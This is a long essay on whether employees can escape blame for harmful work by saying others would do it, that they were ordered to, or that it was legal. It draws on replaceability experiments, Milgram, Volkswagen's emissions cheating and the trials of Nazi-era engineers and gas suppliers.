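Economists have tested how people behave when they can tell themselves that somebody else would cause the harm if they refused. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk and Szech (2016) offered students in Bonn 10 euros each to let a healthy young mouse die. The students first watched a video of mice being gassed. Of the 124 who decided alone, 45.9 per cent took the money.

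Another 128 students decided in groups of eight whether to have mice killed, with eight mice per group. Anyone who agreed got 10 euros, and anyone who refused got nothing. If even one member agreed, all eight mice died. In this version 58.6 per cent took the money, and the mice in every group died. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died anyway, but the students learned this only afterwards.

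In the groups, a refusal changed the outcome only if the other seven students also refused. If those seven had refused as often as the students who decided alone (54.1 per cent), the chance of this would have been 0.541 multiplied by itself seven times, or about 1.4 per cent, so students who thought their choice was unlikely to matter were correct. With eight mice at stake, refusing would have saved about 0.11 of a mouse on average, compared with one mouse for a student deciding alone.

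They were also much more likely to take the money. Seventeen students guessed that nobody else in their group would agree to the killing, and only one of the 17 agreed to it. Some may have adjusted their guesses to feel better about their choice, since Falk and Szech asked for them just after the decision. About 10 per cent of the students refused even though they put their chance of making a difference at zero. Like the people who avoided immoral work in the wage experiments, they apparently did not want to take part.

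In a later version of the paper, *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) repeated the test with a choice between keeping 10 euros and giving 15 euros to a charity for children with cancer. Students were again more selfish in groups. When they chose in turn, hardly anyone gave up the money after learning that an earlier member of the group had taken it. Students with no stake in the game made guesses similar to the players' about how others would behave, which makes it less likely that the players invented their guesses as an excuse.

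### Is it the market or the replacement?

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020), in *Morals in multi-unit markets*, tested the excuse in a setting more like business. Five buyers and five sellers traded, and every trade cancelled a donation of 1.50 euros for measles vaccines. Early trades were profitable, but the last few gave the buyer and seller only 20 cents to share.

In one version each person could trade once, and in another up to three times, so anyone who held back reduced the total number of trades. In a final version any one trader could make all 15 trades, so holding back only left the profit to somebody else. Trading reached 75.5 per cent of the level expected from completely selfish people in the one-trade version, 78.3 per cent in the three-trade version and 99 per cent in the version with no individual limit. The share of people who tried to make the 20-cent trades rose from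 16 to 32 to 83 per cent across the three versions.

Ziegler and colleagues tested whether a few greedy people had produced this result by trading repeatedly while everyone else held back. They formed groups of people who all valued the donations about as much as the typical participant did, and these groups traded just as much. Participants also traded despite knowing that most people would disapprove. In every version, they on average rated giving up a donation for a small profit as somewhat inappropriate or worse.

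*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) found that repeating a decision lowered people's moral standards, while bargaining made no detectable difference. An earlier mouse experiment by Falk and Szech (2013) had seemed to show that bargaining erodes morals, but it compared people who decided once, alone, with people who bargained ten times. The 2020 study had people decide alone or bargain, either once or ten times, over a 60-franc donation for leprosy surgery in India. Among people who decided once, 41.2 per cent of those acting alone and 41.8 per cent of those bargaining would give up the donation for 10 francs or less. Over ten rounds, 69.4 per cent of those acting alone and 74.5 per cent of those bargaining would do so at least once, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

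The question is still open, because Ziegler and colleagues found some effect of markets even after allowing for repetition. Over four rounds, 59 per cent of people deciding alone at least once gave up a donation for no more than it was worth, compared with 89 per cent of those in the one-trade market. But trading became almost fully selfish only when traders could replace one another.

People may rely less on the excuse when a clear social norm condemns the selfish act. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, describe their data as consistent with this possibility. They had been more confident in an earlier version, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), which reported that participants did not use the excuse at all where such a norm existed. The traders in Amsterdam ignored a norm, but it may have been a mild one, since they rated the act only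 "somewhat" inappropriate.

The excuse that someone else would do the job can also weaken the norm against taking part in harm. In a survey experiment reported in *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026), people chose between money for themselves and lower carbon emissions. When they could assume that somebody else would consume whatever they gave up, they chose more selfishly and thought selfish choices more common and more acceptable. Observers also seem to be more lenient toward people who are easy to replace. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2023) reports three experiments in which people held someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace.

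### What the recruit can fairly claim

These experiments show that the excuse is tempting, but not whether it is sound. The students in groups of eight reasoned correctly about their own chances of making a difference, and every mouse died. When students decided alone, more than half of the mice survived. Each student in a group could truthfully say that refusing would probably have saved nothing, but this was true partly because the others were willing to let the mice die, and each of them could say the same about the rest of the group.

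A recruit who correctly predicts that the company would find another engineer learns something about the consequences of refusing, but much less about their own blame for accepting. If a rival had taken the job, the rival, not the recruit, would have been answerable to the borrowers. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide the losses of the energy company Enron, said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it." Falk and colleagues quote him alongside Boris Johnson, who as British foreign secretary defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 2016 by saying that other Western countries would supply weapons with fewer scruples.

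Johnson's version is better than the plain excuse because it includes a reason to prefer the person who stays. The recruit could have such a reason, but only if it affects what they do. Gardner's condition for the lender of burglary tools also applies here. The recruit can cite the worse outcome only if avoiding it was one of their reasons for taking the job. Someone who took it for the salary and learned about the keener rival later did not have that reason.

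Suppose the recruit does mean to make the design less harmful, and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of persuading the managers to make a change that would spare a tenth of the borrowers. The change would save $300,000 a year, so the expected saving from trying is $30,000 a year. Refusing the job would have saved an expected $125,000 through the delay, and it would take a little over four years of trying to match that. If the chance of success were one in two, it would take ten months. An engineer who takes the job on this basis should be able to name the change before signing, and should leave if the managers rule it out.

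## Do an employer's orders, a professional role or the law take over the responsibility?

The recruit's last two replies to the angry borrower were "I was told to" and "It is legal". The first attributes the decision to the managers and the second to the legislators. A rich engineer whom nobody could replace might give the same replies, so they don't depend on needing the money or on a rival being keen to take the job.

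An engineer can have ordinary reasons to follow an order. The manager may know something the engineer doesn't, such as that a lawyer has checked the design, and twenty people can't build software together if each follows a private plan. But an engineer who can see what the payment screen is for learns nothing reassuring from being told to build it. The order helps the recruit only if it can make an otherwise wrong act acceptable. Philosophers use the term "role morality" for the view that a job or profession can make such an act acceptable.

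### Why engineers might leave the decision to others

Samuel Florman, an American civil engineer who wrote several books defending his profession, gave the best-known argument for leaving decisions about the use of technology to others. He wrote in 1983 that soldiers don't decide when to go to war and judges don't write the laws. The encyclopedia article *Engineering Ethics* quotes him asking why we should want engineers "to decide the uses to which we put our technology". Florman thought engineering ethics was mostly a matter of reliability, since people count on engineers to be careful and accurate. He saw little room for anything more between obeying the law and following one's private conscience.

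Florman also compared engineers with doctors and lawyers, arguing that if everybody is entitled to medical care and legal representation, every legitimate business, public agency and citizens' group should be able to get expert engineering advice. Engineers will therefore sometimes work for causes they don't believe in, though he added that they should do so only within the limits of conscience.

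Engineers disagree about politics as much as other people do. Groce, a computer scientist who reviewed Florman's *The Existential Pleasures of Engineering*, reports that Florman thought it absurd and intolerant to expect them all to take one position on complex social questions. Florman also thought that the public and its politicians had chosen many of the harms blamed on engineers. In *Sampler*, a selection from his books, he points out that engineers neither make the laws nor control the money. They could easily add more safety features if citizens asked for safety at any cost, but citizens don't ask for that. He also warned that "a system that relies upon heroism is neither stable nor efficient".

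Much of this is right. Suppose a town votes to build a bypass, and its engineers would have preferred better buses. If they all refused to draw the plans, a few specialists would be overruling thousands of voters. The engineers can argue against the bypass at the public meeting, like anyone else, and then build it well.

But neither the public nor the borrowers had any say in the hidden due dates, and the design works only as long as borrowers don't understand it. Leaving the choice "to the public" therefore means leaving it to the managers who collect the fees. According to *Engineering Ethics*, the usual reply to Florman is that engineers are in the best position to tell the public what a technology is likely to do. They can do that without deciding for the public, so Florman's argument gives them no reason to keep quiet, let alone to build something meant to keep borrowers uninformed.

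### The executioner of Paris

Charles-Henri Sanson executed criminals for Louis XVI. After the Revolution he executed the king, and then members of one defeated faction after another, often people who had recently been giving him orders. In *Professional Detachment* (1995), the political theorist Applbaum constructed the best defence Sanson could have offered and set it against the objections of Louis-Sébastien Mercier, a writer of the time. The teaching notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26: Applbaum, “Professional Detachment”* lay out the debate.

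Mercier accuses Sanson of killing people for pay. Sanson replies that soldiers, doctors and lawyers are paid too, and that his profession has high technical and ethical standards. His better argument is about the division of labour between the tribunal, which decides who is guilty, and the executioner, who carries out the sentence. If the executioner let his own opinions interfere, Sanson says, arbitrary power would replace the rule of law. Mercier answers that the law may require executions, but it doesn't require any particular person to become an executioner. Sanson thinks it is incoherent to approve of capital punishment but condemn the man who carries it out.

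Mercier also objects that Sanson will kill for any boss. Sanson replies that he serves public order, because without an official executioner there would be mobs. He says he would resign if the state became too unstable for his work to keep the peace. He accepts that this means executing innocent people whom an authorised court has condemned. He argues that if he carried out only the sentences he agreed with, he would be killing people because he personally had condemned them, and would be no better than an assassin. Mercier answers that he is only asking Sanson to refuse some of the killings his role requires, not to kill anyone extra.

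Mercier seems to win that exchange. Sanson could refuse to behead anyone he knows to be innocent and still behead only people the court has condemned. His argument works better for less terrible jobs. An election official who counted only the votes she approved of would make elections pointless, so she has to set her opinions aside. She can do so with a clear conscience because the voters are entitled to decide the result.

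Sanson cannot claim that his job hid from him what he was doing. The MIT notes contrast him with Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official whose bureaucratic language helped him avoid thinking about his victims. Many engineers are somewhere between the two, because someone working from a ticket in a project tracker sees less of what the work does than an executioner at a guillotine.

Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, extends the argument to lawyers, lobbyists and business executives with a story about two countries. In Badland, people pursue their own interests by every trick they can get away with, such as selling a neighbour a worthless painting or dumping toxic waste near somebody's garden. In Roland, people play the same tricks on the same victims, but always on behalf of a client. They are proud of how faithfully they do their duty, though their victims are no better off than Badland's.

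Applbaum calls this the problem of hired hands and asks how someone could be obliged to do for a client what it would be wrong to do for themselves. He rejects the reply that the job changes what the act is. A company that describes a broken promise as mere "nonperformance of a contract" has still broken a promise. Likewise, "reducing the visibility of due dates" in the recruit's job description still means hiding them.

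Applbaum takes more seriously the idea that one-sided work can add up to a fair result. A defence lawyer may ignore the case for conviction because a prosecutor will make it and a judge will hear both. Applbaum thinks anyone who defends their conduct this way must show that the system really does produce a good result from everyone's one-sided efforts. They must also show that a good system gives each person in it permission to act badly, which doesn't follow automatically from the good result. For example, he notes that a society may benefit when many conflicting beliefs circulate, but that this doesn't justify anyone in spreading a claim they think is false.

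The lending company fails at the first step. Nobody at the company has the job of speaking for the borrowers, and no regulator has looked at the menus. The engineers are like a defence lawyer in a courtroom with no prosecutor and no judge. If an independent reviewer with the power to block designs had tested a borderline screen on real borrowers and approved it, an engineer with doubts could reasonably defer, because the reviewer would have better evidence and a duty to consider the people affected. Approval of the hidden dates would give an engineer much less reason to defer, because anyone who has read the specification can see what is wrong with them.

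### Is it enough that the design is legal?

Legislators have a better claim than managers to decide on the public's behalf. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 1 Chapter Summary*, from an engineering ethics textbook, points out that everyone accepts that some legal acts are wrong. But an engineer could argue that the law reflects how much risk the public will accept, and that engineers shouldn't substitute their own judgment. Car designers rely on something like this argument. Everybody knows that cars kill people even at legal speeds, and legislators have allowed driving anyway, with rules about brakes, belts and licences.

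This argument assumes that legislators considered the risk. In 1912 the rules for British ships set the number of lifeboats by tonnage, and the top category covered every ship of 10,000 tons or more. Officials had drawn up that scale in 1894, when hardly any ships were much bigger. The *Titanic* was about 46,000 tons. Its 20 boats could hold 1,178 people, more than the law required, but it sailed with about 2,200. Alexander Carlisle, who had helped design the ship, told the official inquiry that he had thought it should have more boats. He had proposed equipment that could carry them, but the owners decided the number.

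The law let such a ship sail without lifeboat places for nearly half the people on board because Parliament hadn't updated the rule, not because it had decided those places were unnecessary. The owners could truthfully say they had obeyed the law, but passengers could learn almost nothing from this about whether they were safe.

Software can also harm people before the law forbids it. Since 2024 the European Union's Digital Services Act has barred online platforms from designing their interfaces to deceive or manipulate users. People whom a platform tricked in 2023 lost as much money as they would have a year later. The new law hardly changed what the platform's engineers owed to users, though it did change what they could be punished for.

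Legality is therefore good evidence that an act is acceptable when lawmakers knew about the harm and listened to the people likely to suffer it before deciding to allow it. The mere absence of a law against the act is much weaker evidence, and weaker still if the employer lobbied against one. Engineers often learn about a new harm years before lawmakers do, so an engineer who waits for a law leaves the first victims unprotected. The recruit might have a reasonable defence if lawmakers had debated hidden due dates and concluded that borrowers could look after themselves, but would still be deceiving people for money.

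### What the professions ask of their members

Florman's critics can also cite the profession's own rules. Early American codes put loyalty to employers and clients first. According to *Engineering Ethics*, the Engineers' Council for Professional Development made the public's health, welfare and safety the paramount obligation in 1974, and nearly every engineering society now does the same. The first canon of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public".

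The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was slower to use the phrase "hold paramount", which is in its current code. Herkert (2004), in *Microethics, Macroethics, and Professional Engineering Societies*, quotes its 1990 code, in which members only accepted responsibility for making decisions "consistent with" public safety, health and welfare. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer scientists, bases its 2018 code on the understanding that "the public good is always the primary consideration". Members must avoid harm, and the exceptions do not include an employer's instruction.

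In practice the codes still leave employers a lot of freedom. NSPE's *Criticism of Engineering in Products* recalls an opinion by NSPE's ethics board about engineers who had to design a commercial product of lower quality. The board held that they should not question the company's business decision but were obliged to point out any safety hazards. In another case, engineers believed a product was unsafe, and NSPE considered them justified in refusing to take part for as long as they held that view.

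In a later case about money, an engineer at a defence contractor kept insisting that his employer hold its subcontractors to their specifications, which he thought would save the government a great deal. The board decided that he had a right to keep pressing the matter as a question of personal conscience, but no obligation to. By this reasoning, a lending engineer whose only objection was that the fees were too high would not be obliged to protest.

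Hiding the due date is different because it is deceptive. NSPE's code requires engineers to avoid conduct that deceives the public, whether or not anyone is in danger. The ACM's examples of harm include unjustified damage to property and reputation, and the ACM says its list is incomplete. So an engineer who followed either code could sell expensive loans, perhaps reluctantly, but could not build this payment screen.

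Professional codes of ethics mostly bind people who have agreed to them, and most American engineers don't belong to a professional society. The ACM and IEEE can expel members who break their codes, but a programmer doesn't need to belong to either to get a job.

Members who obey the code may not get much help either. Herkert describes how IEEE opened an ethics hotline in 1996, which professionals used to report falsified quality tests and design flaws that could endanger the public. IEEE's executive committee suspended the hotline in 1997, after less than a year, and later rejected a task force's recommendation to bring it back. In 1998 IEEE barred its ethics committee from advising individuals, although its code still told members to support colleagues who followed it. Opponents worried about legal liability and about getting between engineers and their employers. Herkert suspects corporate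 influence also played a part, since many of the society's leaders had become managers.

### Who can lose a licence?

A state licensing board has stronger penalties than a professional society. It can fine engineers or revoke the licences they need to offer engineering services to the public. In 1981 two suspended walkways fell in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The structural engineers, Jack Gillum and Daniel Duncan, argued that by custom the steel fabricator designed the kind of connection that had failed. Missouri revoked their licences anyway, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. The engineer had accepted responsibility by sealing the drawings and could not pass it to the fabricator.

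Most American engineers are unlicensed. States began licensing engineers in the early 1900s to protect the public from faulty designs. Elden explains in *Should Exempted Engineers in Industry Be Expected to Protect the Public* that business interests then won an exemption for engineers who work in industry, on the premise that the company would take responsibility for faulty products. Elden thinks the exemption has removed engineers' motive to get a licence and has led companies to treat them as just another worker.

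Software engineers are even further outside the licensing system. American licensing boards offered a professional examination in software engineering from 2013, but only 81 people took it, and its organisers dropped it in 2019. Few programmers had a use for the licence, and employers rarely asked for it.

A licence can also help an engineer resist, because a manager has to take "I would lose my licence" seriously. *Engineering Ethics* notes that most engineers can't give that answer. Without a licence, the recruit can only say that the design is wrong.

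The premise behind the exemption doesn't excuse the recruit, because a company's liability doesn't remove its employees' own liability. The exemption changed who may discipline an engineer, but nobody asked the people who use the products whether they would release the engineers from blame.

### The engineers at Volkswagen

Criminal courts can punish an engineer without a licensing board's permission. In the mid-2000s Volkswagen was developing a diesel engine for the American market. Its engineers could not meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and still produce a car that customers would want to buy. They wrote software that used signs such as the car's speed and steering to detect when it was on a laboratory test bench. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.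 Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars with such software in the United States and about 11 million worldwide.

According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, some lower-level engineers objected to the software in 2006 and took the matter to a more senior supervisor. He decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. After that, they had no good reason to hope that someone higher up had checked the law.

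James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act. His lawyers said he was not the mastermind and had acted from misplaced loyalty to his employer. He had also cooperated with the investigation. Prosecutors asked for three years in prison and a $20,000 fine, but the judge imposed a harsher sentence and said he hoped it would deter other engineers and executives in the industry.

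Oliver Schmidt, who ran Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, helped mislead regulators about why its cars polluted so much. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to violating the Clean Air Act. Before sentencing, he wrote to the judge that he had followed a script approved by his superiors and a company lawyer, and that he felt misused by the company. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four more former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud, though those judgments were still open to appeal.

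| Defendant | Court | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| James Liang, engineer | Detroit, 2017 | 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine |
| Oliver Schmidt, manager | Detroit, 2017 | 7 years in prison and a $400,000 fine |
| Former head of diesel development | Braunschweig, 2025 | 4 years and 6 months in prison |
| Former head of drive electronics | Braunschweig, 2025 | 2 years and 7 months in prison |
| Two other former managers | Braunschweig, 2025 | Suspended sentences |

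Rank and cooperation may have affected how long each spent in prison, but following orders did not clear any of them. Courts' reluctance to accept this defence is better known from the superior-orders rule in war crimes law, but ordinary criminal law is hardly more lenient towards employees who knowingly commit fraud.

Volkswagen's software was illegal and the payment screen isn't, so the Volkswagen case doesn't answer every part of the recruit's defence. The two designs are still morally similar, since both work by keeping the people who would object from finding out. If the lending company moved its due dates to the front page whenever a regulator tested the site, it would be copying Volkswagen's method almost exactly.

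### What orders do to people

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale are the usual evidence that ordinary people will do terrible things under orders. In the version he published in 1963, an experimenter told each of 40 men to give another man an electric shock for every mistake in a memory test, and to raise the shock by 15 volts each time. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. Twenty-six of the men (65 per cent) continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

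In one of Milgram's many variations, the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, and only about a fifth of participants continued to the highest shock. In another, closer to an engineer's position, somebody else worked the shock machine while the participant did a supporting task, and 37 out of 40 participants (92.5 per cent) stayed until the end.

Later research gives less reason to treat Milgram's 65 per cent obedience rate as general. In *Meta-Milgram* (2014), Haslam, Loughnan and Perry combined 21 of the variations, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6 per cent obeyed completely. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020), Perry and colleagues reanalysed an unpublished study from Milgram's archive and found that participants who fully believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. Some of the obedience therefore probably came from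 people who suspected that nobody was being hurt.

People in Milgram's experiment may not have been obeying orders. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, repeated the experiment but stopped it once participants had shown whether they would go past 150 volts. Of the 40 participants, 28 were ready to. The experimenter had a fixed series of prompts for people who hesitated, ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." Everyone who heard that last prompt refused. The earlier prompts, which appealed to the needs of the experiment, worked better. Some psychologists conclude that participants carried on because they trusted the scientist and wanted to help with the research. If so, many engineers may go along with a harmful project because they believe in the company rather than because they were told to.

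Caspar and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, tested whether orders change how an action feels. Sixty people took turns pressing a key that could take a small sum of money from a partner. In one group, the key could also give the partner a painful shock. Sometimes they chose freely, and sometimes an experimenter stood by and told them what to do. A tone sounded a fraction of a second after each key press, and they estimated the delay.

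People usually perceive a voluntary action and its result as closer together in time than they really are. Participants judged the delay to be longer when acting under orders than when they chose freely, as if the action were less voluntary. In a second experiment, orders also weakened the brain's response to the tone. Psychologists dispute how well the estimated delay measures a sense of control, and losing a few pence is far from real harm. But the result suggests that people who say "it didn't feel like my decision" are not always making it up afterwards.

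The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid the guilt they would normally feel. He listed eight, including using a harmless name for the harm, passing responsibility to an authority, spreading it through a group and blaming the victim. An engineer at the lending company could use these four by saying that the due dates are "secondary items", that the managers made the decision, that 19 colleagues helped and that borrowers should read more carefully.

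Bandura, Michael Osofsky and Philip Zimbardo surveyed 246 staff at three prisons in the American South for *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (2005). The staff who carried out executions showed the most moral disengagement, while those who supported the prisoners and families showed much less. The survey can't show whether the job changed the executioners or attracted people who could already do it without much distress.

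### Feeling less responsible

These findings don't show that people under orders are less responsible to the degree that they feel less responsible. Blame depends on what people did, what they knew and whether they could have done otherwise. Caspar's participants knew what the key did on every trial and could have refused to press it. Being told to press it changed how they experienced the act but didn't change any of those facts.

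If feelings of guilt settled who is responsible, a company could make its engineers nearly blameless by giving them more orders and using blander names for things. People can also feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong, as the careful driver who hit the cat may.

Milgram's participants show how convenient it can be to feel less responsible. He asked them afterwards to divide responsibility for the shocks between the experimenter, the victim and themselves. Those who had obeyed took about 36 per cent, compared with about 48 per cent among those who had refused. Both groups gave the experimenter a little under 40 per cent. The obedient participants shifted the difference to the victim, assigning the victim about 25 per cent, twice as much as the others did.

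A better argument for leniency is that so many of Milgram's participants kept pressing the switches, which shows that the situation was confusing and hard to leave. This is a reason to blame them somewhat less than people who thought of the shocks themselves, and to put more of the blame on anyone who sets up such a situation outside an experiment. It does not amount to duress. The reasoning behind that defence is similar, since it may seem unfair to blame people for doing what most of us would have done, but duress also depends on what they would have lost by refusing. Milgram's participants would have lost nothing, because he had told them that the money was theirs whatever happened.

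Obeying orders is a weaker excuse for an engineer than for Milgram's participants, whose sessions lasted less than an hour, with a scientist beside them and hardly any time to think. The recruit will work on the payment screen for months and go home every evening. That leaves plenty of time to ask a more personal form of Applbaum's question about hired hands, which is whether the recruit would hide due dates from customers of their own lending business. If not, a manager's instruction hasn't given them the reason they lacked.

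## What do wartime cases show?

After the Second World War, engineers and businessmen who had supplied the Nazi state gave interrogators and judges nearly all the excuses that the recruit gave the angry borrower. They had helped do something far worse than charge late fees, but many of their letters and files survive, and courts had to decide which excuses to accept.

### The furnace builders of Auschwitz

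J. A. Topf & Sons, a family company in Erfurt, Germany, made brewing equipment and, as a sideline, furnaces for city crematoria. In 1939 it began selling furnaces to the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps. Its engineer Kurt Prüfer designed the furnaces for Auschwitz-Birkenau, where the SS gassed Jews from all over Europe and burned their bodies. His colleague Karl Schultze designed the ventilation for the gas chambers. The Topf & Sons Place of Remembrance, a museum on the factory site, explains in *Accessories and Accomplices within the Company* that the engineers knew what the ventilation was for while still planning it. Prüfer visited Birkenau at least a dozen times and proposed improvements of his own, such as warming a gas chamber with waste heat from the furnaces.

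In September 1942 another engineer, Fritz Sander, wrote to the owners, the brothers Ludwig and Ernst Wolfgang Topf, about a four-storey furnace that would burn bodies continuously. *Topf & Sons as Partners of the SS*, from the Topf & Sons Place of Remembrance, reproduces part of the letter, in which Sander wrote that one had to regard such a furnace "purely as a facility for extermination". He wanted a patent quickly because he assumed that the authorities were asking other companies too, but the furnace was never built.

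It is hard to find a motive in proportion to the crime. SS orders made up less than 2 per cent of Topf & Sons' turnover. An exhibition leaflet from the Topf & Sons Place of Remembrance describes neither the owners nor the engineers as fanatical Nazis. Heinrich Messing, who installed the ventilation, was a communist whom the Nazis had imprisoned in Buchenwald. The historian Rüdiger Bender, interviewed for *When business helped a genocide*, suspects that Prüfer and Sander disliked each other and were competing to be the better engineer.

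In February 1941 Prüfer resigned over his pay. He was the only engineer at the company who built furnaces, so his departure would have given the brothers an easy way to stop doing business with the SS. They kept him by giving him a raise, which Bender puts at 24 Reichsmarks.

Soviet officers arrested Prüfer, Schultze, Sander and the works director, Gustav Braun, in March 1946. The Florida Center for Instructional Technology's *Testimony of Crematorium Engineers* reproduces parts of the interrogations. Sander said that as a German engineer he had a duty to help win the war, just as an engineer who built warplanes did. Schultze said he had acted on Ludwig Topf's instructions, respected his country's laws and feared losing his position and possibly being arrested. He claimed he had thought the people killed at Auschwitz were criminals. According to Facing History & Ourselves' *The Technology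 of Mass Murder*, Prüfer said that he had a contract with Topf, that the work was important to the state and that the Gestapo, the secret police, would have killed him if he had refused.

None of these defences is convincing. Killing prisoners did nothing to win the war, whether or not building warplanes can be justified. Schultze had been in Auschwitz with Prüfer in the spring of 1943, when Prüfer saw the bodies of about 60 men and women of different ages waiting for the furnaces. His appeal to German law is also weak. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's article *Topf and Sons* points out that rules from 1934 prohibited burning more than one body at a time, and that Prüfer's designs had broken them since 1939.

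Prüfer's fear of the Gestapo would be a serious excuse if it were well founded. But Facing History & Ourselves notes that scholars have found no evidence that the regime executed any German for refusing to take part in murdering Jews. The Topf & Sons Place of Remembrance concludes that the company could have cut back or ended its dealings with the SS without serious consequences. Prüfer might still have sincerely believed he was in danger, which could lessen his blame, but his record doesn't suggest that he did. He considered leaving over his salary in 1941, and there is no sign that he tried to leave because of the killings.

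The transcripts are poor evidence of what the men had felt, since prisoners in Soviet custody had reason to say whatever might save them, but they are better evidence of what the men knew, because documents from the time confirm much of it. When Prüfer distorted the truth, he did so in his own favour. He told his interrogators that he had learned about the murders in 1943, but Topf & Sons Place of Remembrance's *Preservation of Evidence* dates his knowledge to the spring of 1942. *De ovenbouwers van de Holocaust*, by the criminologists Huisman and van Baar (2010), concludes that the company's justifications seem to have formed only after the Holocaust.

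In April 1945, two weeks after American troops reached Buchenwald, Ludwig Topf met the works council to agree that everyone would say the company had supplied ordinary furnaces, obeyed orders and even prevented epidemics. Topf killed himself a month later. His brother was never tried, and defended what he called "innocent ovens" for the rest of his life. Of the four engineers, Sander died in custody, and a Soviet court sentenced Prüfer, Schultze and Braun to 25 years each. Prüfer died in 1952, and the other two were released in 1955.

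### The gas suppliers

The poison gas, Zyklon B, came from other companies. It was a pesticide for killing lice. Tesch & Stabenow of Hamburg had the exclusive right to sell it east of the Elbe, a region that included Auschwitz. In March 1946 a British military court tried the company's owner, Bruno Tesch; his deputy, Karl Weinbacher; and its senior gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn. The official report, *The Zyklon B Case*, summarises the evidence.

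| Defendant | Evidence that he knew | Control over sales | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesch, owner | Staff recalled his reports and remarks about gassing people | Complete | Guilty |
| Weinbacher, deputy | None directly, only what his job would have shown him | Complete when Tesch was away, about 200 days a year | Guilty |
| Drosihn, technician | He had seen things in the camps "contrary to human dignity" | None proved | Not guilty |

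Tesch's lawyer argued that selling a product with legitimate uses was not a war crime. The prosecution agreed that the gas's main importance in wartime was killing lice, so the case depended on what the sellers knew. A former bookkeeper, Emil Sehm, testified that he had read a report in which Tesch proposed gassing people in the same way as vermin, and offered to train SS men to do it. Sehm had made a note of this but burned it the next day. A typist said that Tesch had told her about the gassing and had seemed as shocked as she was, but Tesch denied both her account and Sehm's.

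The court gave no reasons for its verdicts, so the best guide to them is the summing-up by the judge advocate, the lawyer who advised the officers on the bench. He thought the prosecution's strongest argument was that a businessman as careful as Tesch must have known every detail of his company. By early 1944 Auschwitz was receiving nearly two tons of gas a month. No document or conversation showed that Weinbacher knew what the gas was for, but the judge advocate asked the officers to consider whether a manager who earned a commission on profits would have watched the figures. Tesch said in a statement, held by The National Archives, that all incoming orders passed through Weinbacher's hands.

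The judge advocate said that if Drosihn, the technician, could not have influenced or prevented the deliveries, knowing their purpose could not make him guilty. This is an important limit on complicity. Several typists and bookkeepers at Tesch & Stabenow apparently knew about the gassing, but the British charged none of them.

This limit is narrower than it looks, because the charge concerned only the supply of gas. Drosihn swore that he had never instructed the SS. But according to an exhibition text from Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme (2017), an education project at a former camp near Hamburg, he had taught courses for both the SS and the army. If he did this knowing what the SS might use the training for, he contributed to the murders even though he controlled none of the sales. After his acquittal, he returned to the company as a partner.

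After the court found Tesch and Weinbacher guilty, their lawyers stopped denying guilt and offered excuses. Tesch's lawyer said that Tesch had been under enormous pressure and that the SS would have managed without him. Weinbacher's lawyer mentioned his client's wife and three children, the Gestapo, and the possibility that an employee would think Tesch was responsible for the use of the gas. The court sentenced both men to death, and the British hanged them.

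Another court was more cautious about inferring knowledge from sales. American judges tried the managers of the chemical company IG Farben, some of whom had sat on a board overseeing the firm that controlled Zyklon B. The judges acquitted these board members on the Zyklon B charge, partly because large shipments to concentration camps did not prove that they knew about the murders. Weinbacher was much closer to the daily business, but the case for hanging him was still weak.

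### When did necessity excuse an industrialist?

In 1947 and 1948, American tribunals at Nuremberg tried the leaders of three big German companies, Flick, Krupp and IG Farben. Prosecutors charged them with crimes that included using prisoners of war, deported foreigners and concentration camp inmates as forced labour. The defendants replied that the government had set their production quotas, assigned them the workers and would have punished them severely for refusing. They called this defence necessity, although acting under a threat from the secret police is closer to duress.

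In the Flick case, the plea succeeded for four of the six defendants. The judges thought that the Reich's police were always ready "to mete out savage and immediate punishment", as quoted in a later judgment in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII*. The plea failed for the steel magnate Friedrich Flick and his colleague Bernhard Weiss. With Flick's approval, Weiss had asked for a larger quota of railway freight cars than the government required, and for Russian prisoners to build them. The judges found that the two men did this to keep the factory busy, not from fear.

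The Krupp tribunal rejected the plea of necessity altogether. Necessity requires that a threat overpower a person's will, and the judges found that the defendants had wanted what the government wanted. In the extracts in ICRC's *United States v. Alfried Krupp et al*, the judges also compared what the defendants risked with what their victims suffered. At worst, Alfried Krupp would probably have lost his plant and his managers their posts. In Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume IX*, the judges added that even in a concentration camp, the defendants would have been no worse off than the thousands of people they exposed daily to hunger and air raids. The judges also noted that the defendants contradicted themselves by claiming both to have obeyed out of terror of the Gestapo and to have defied it to help their workers.

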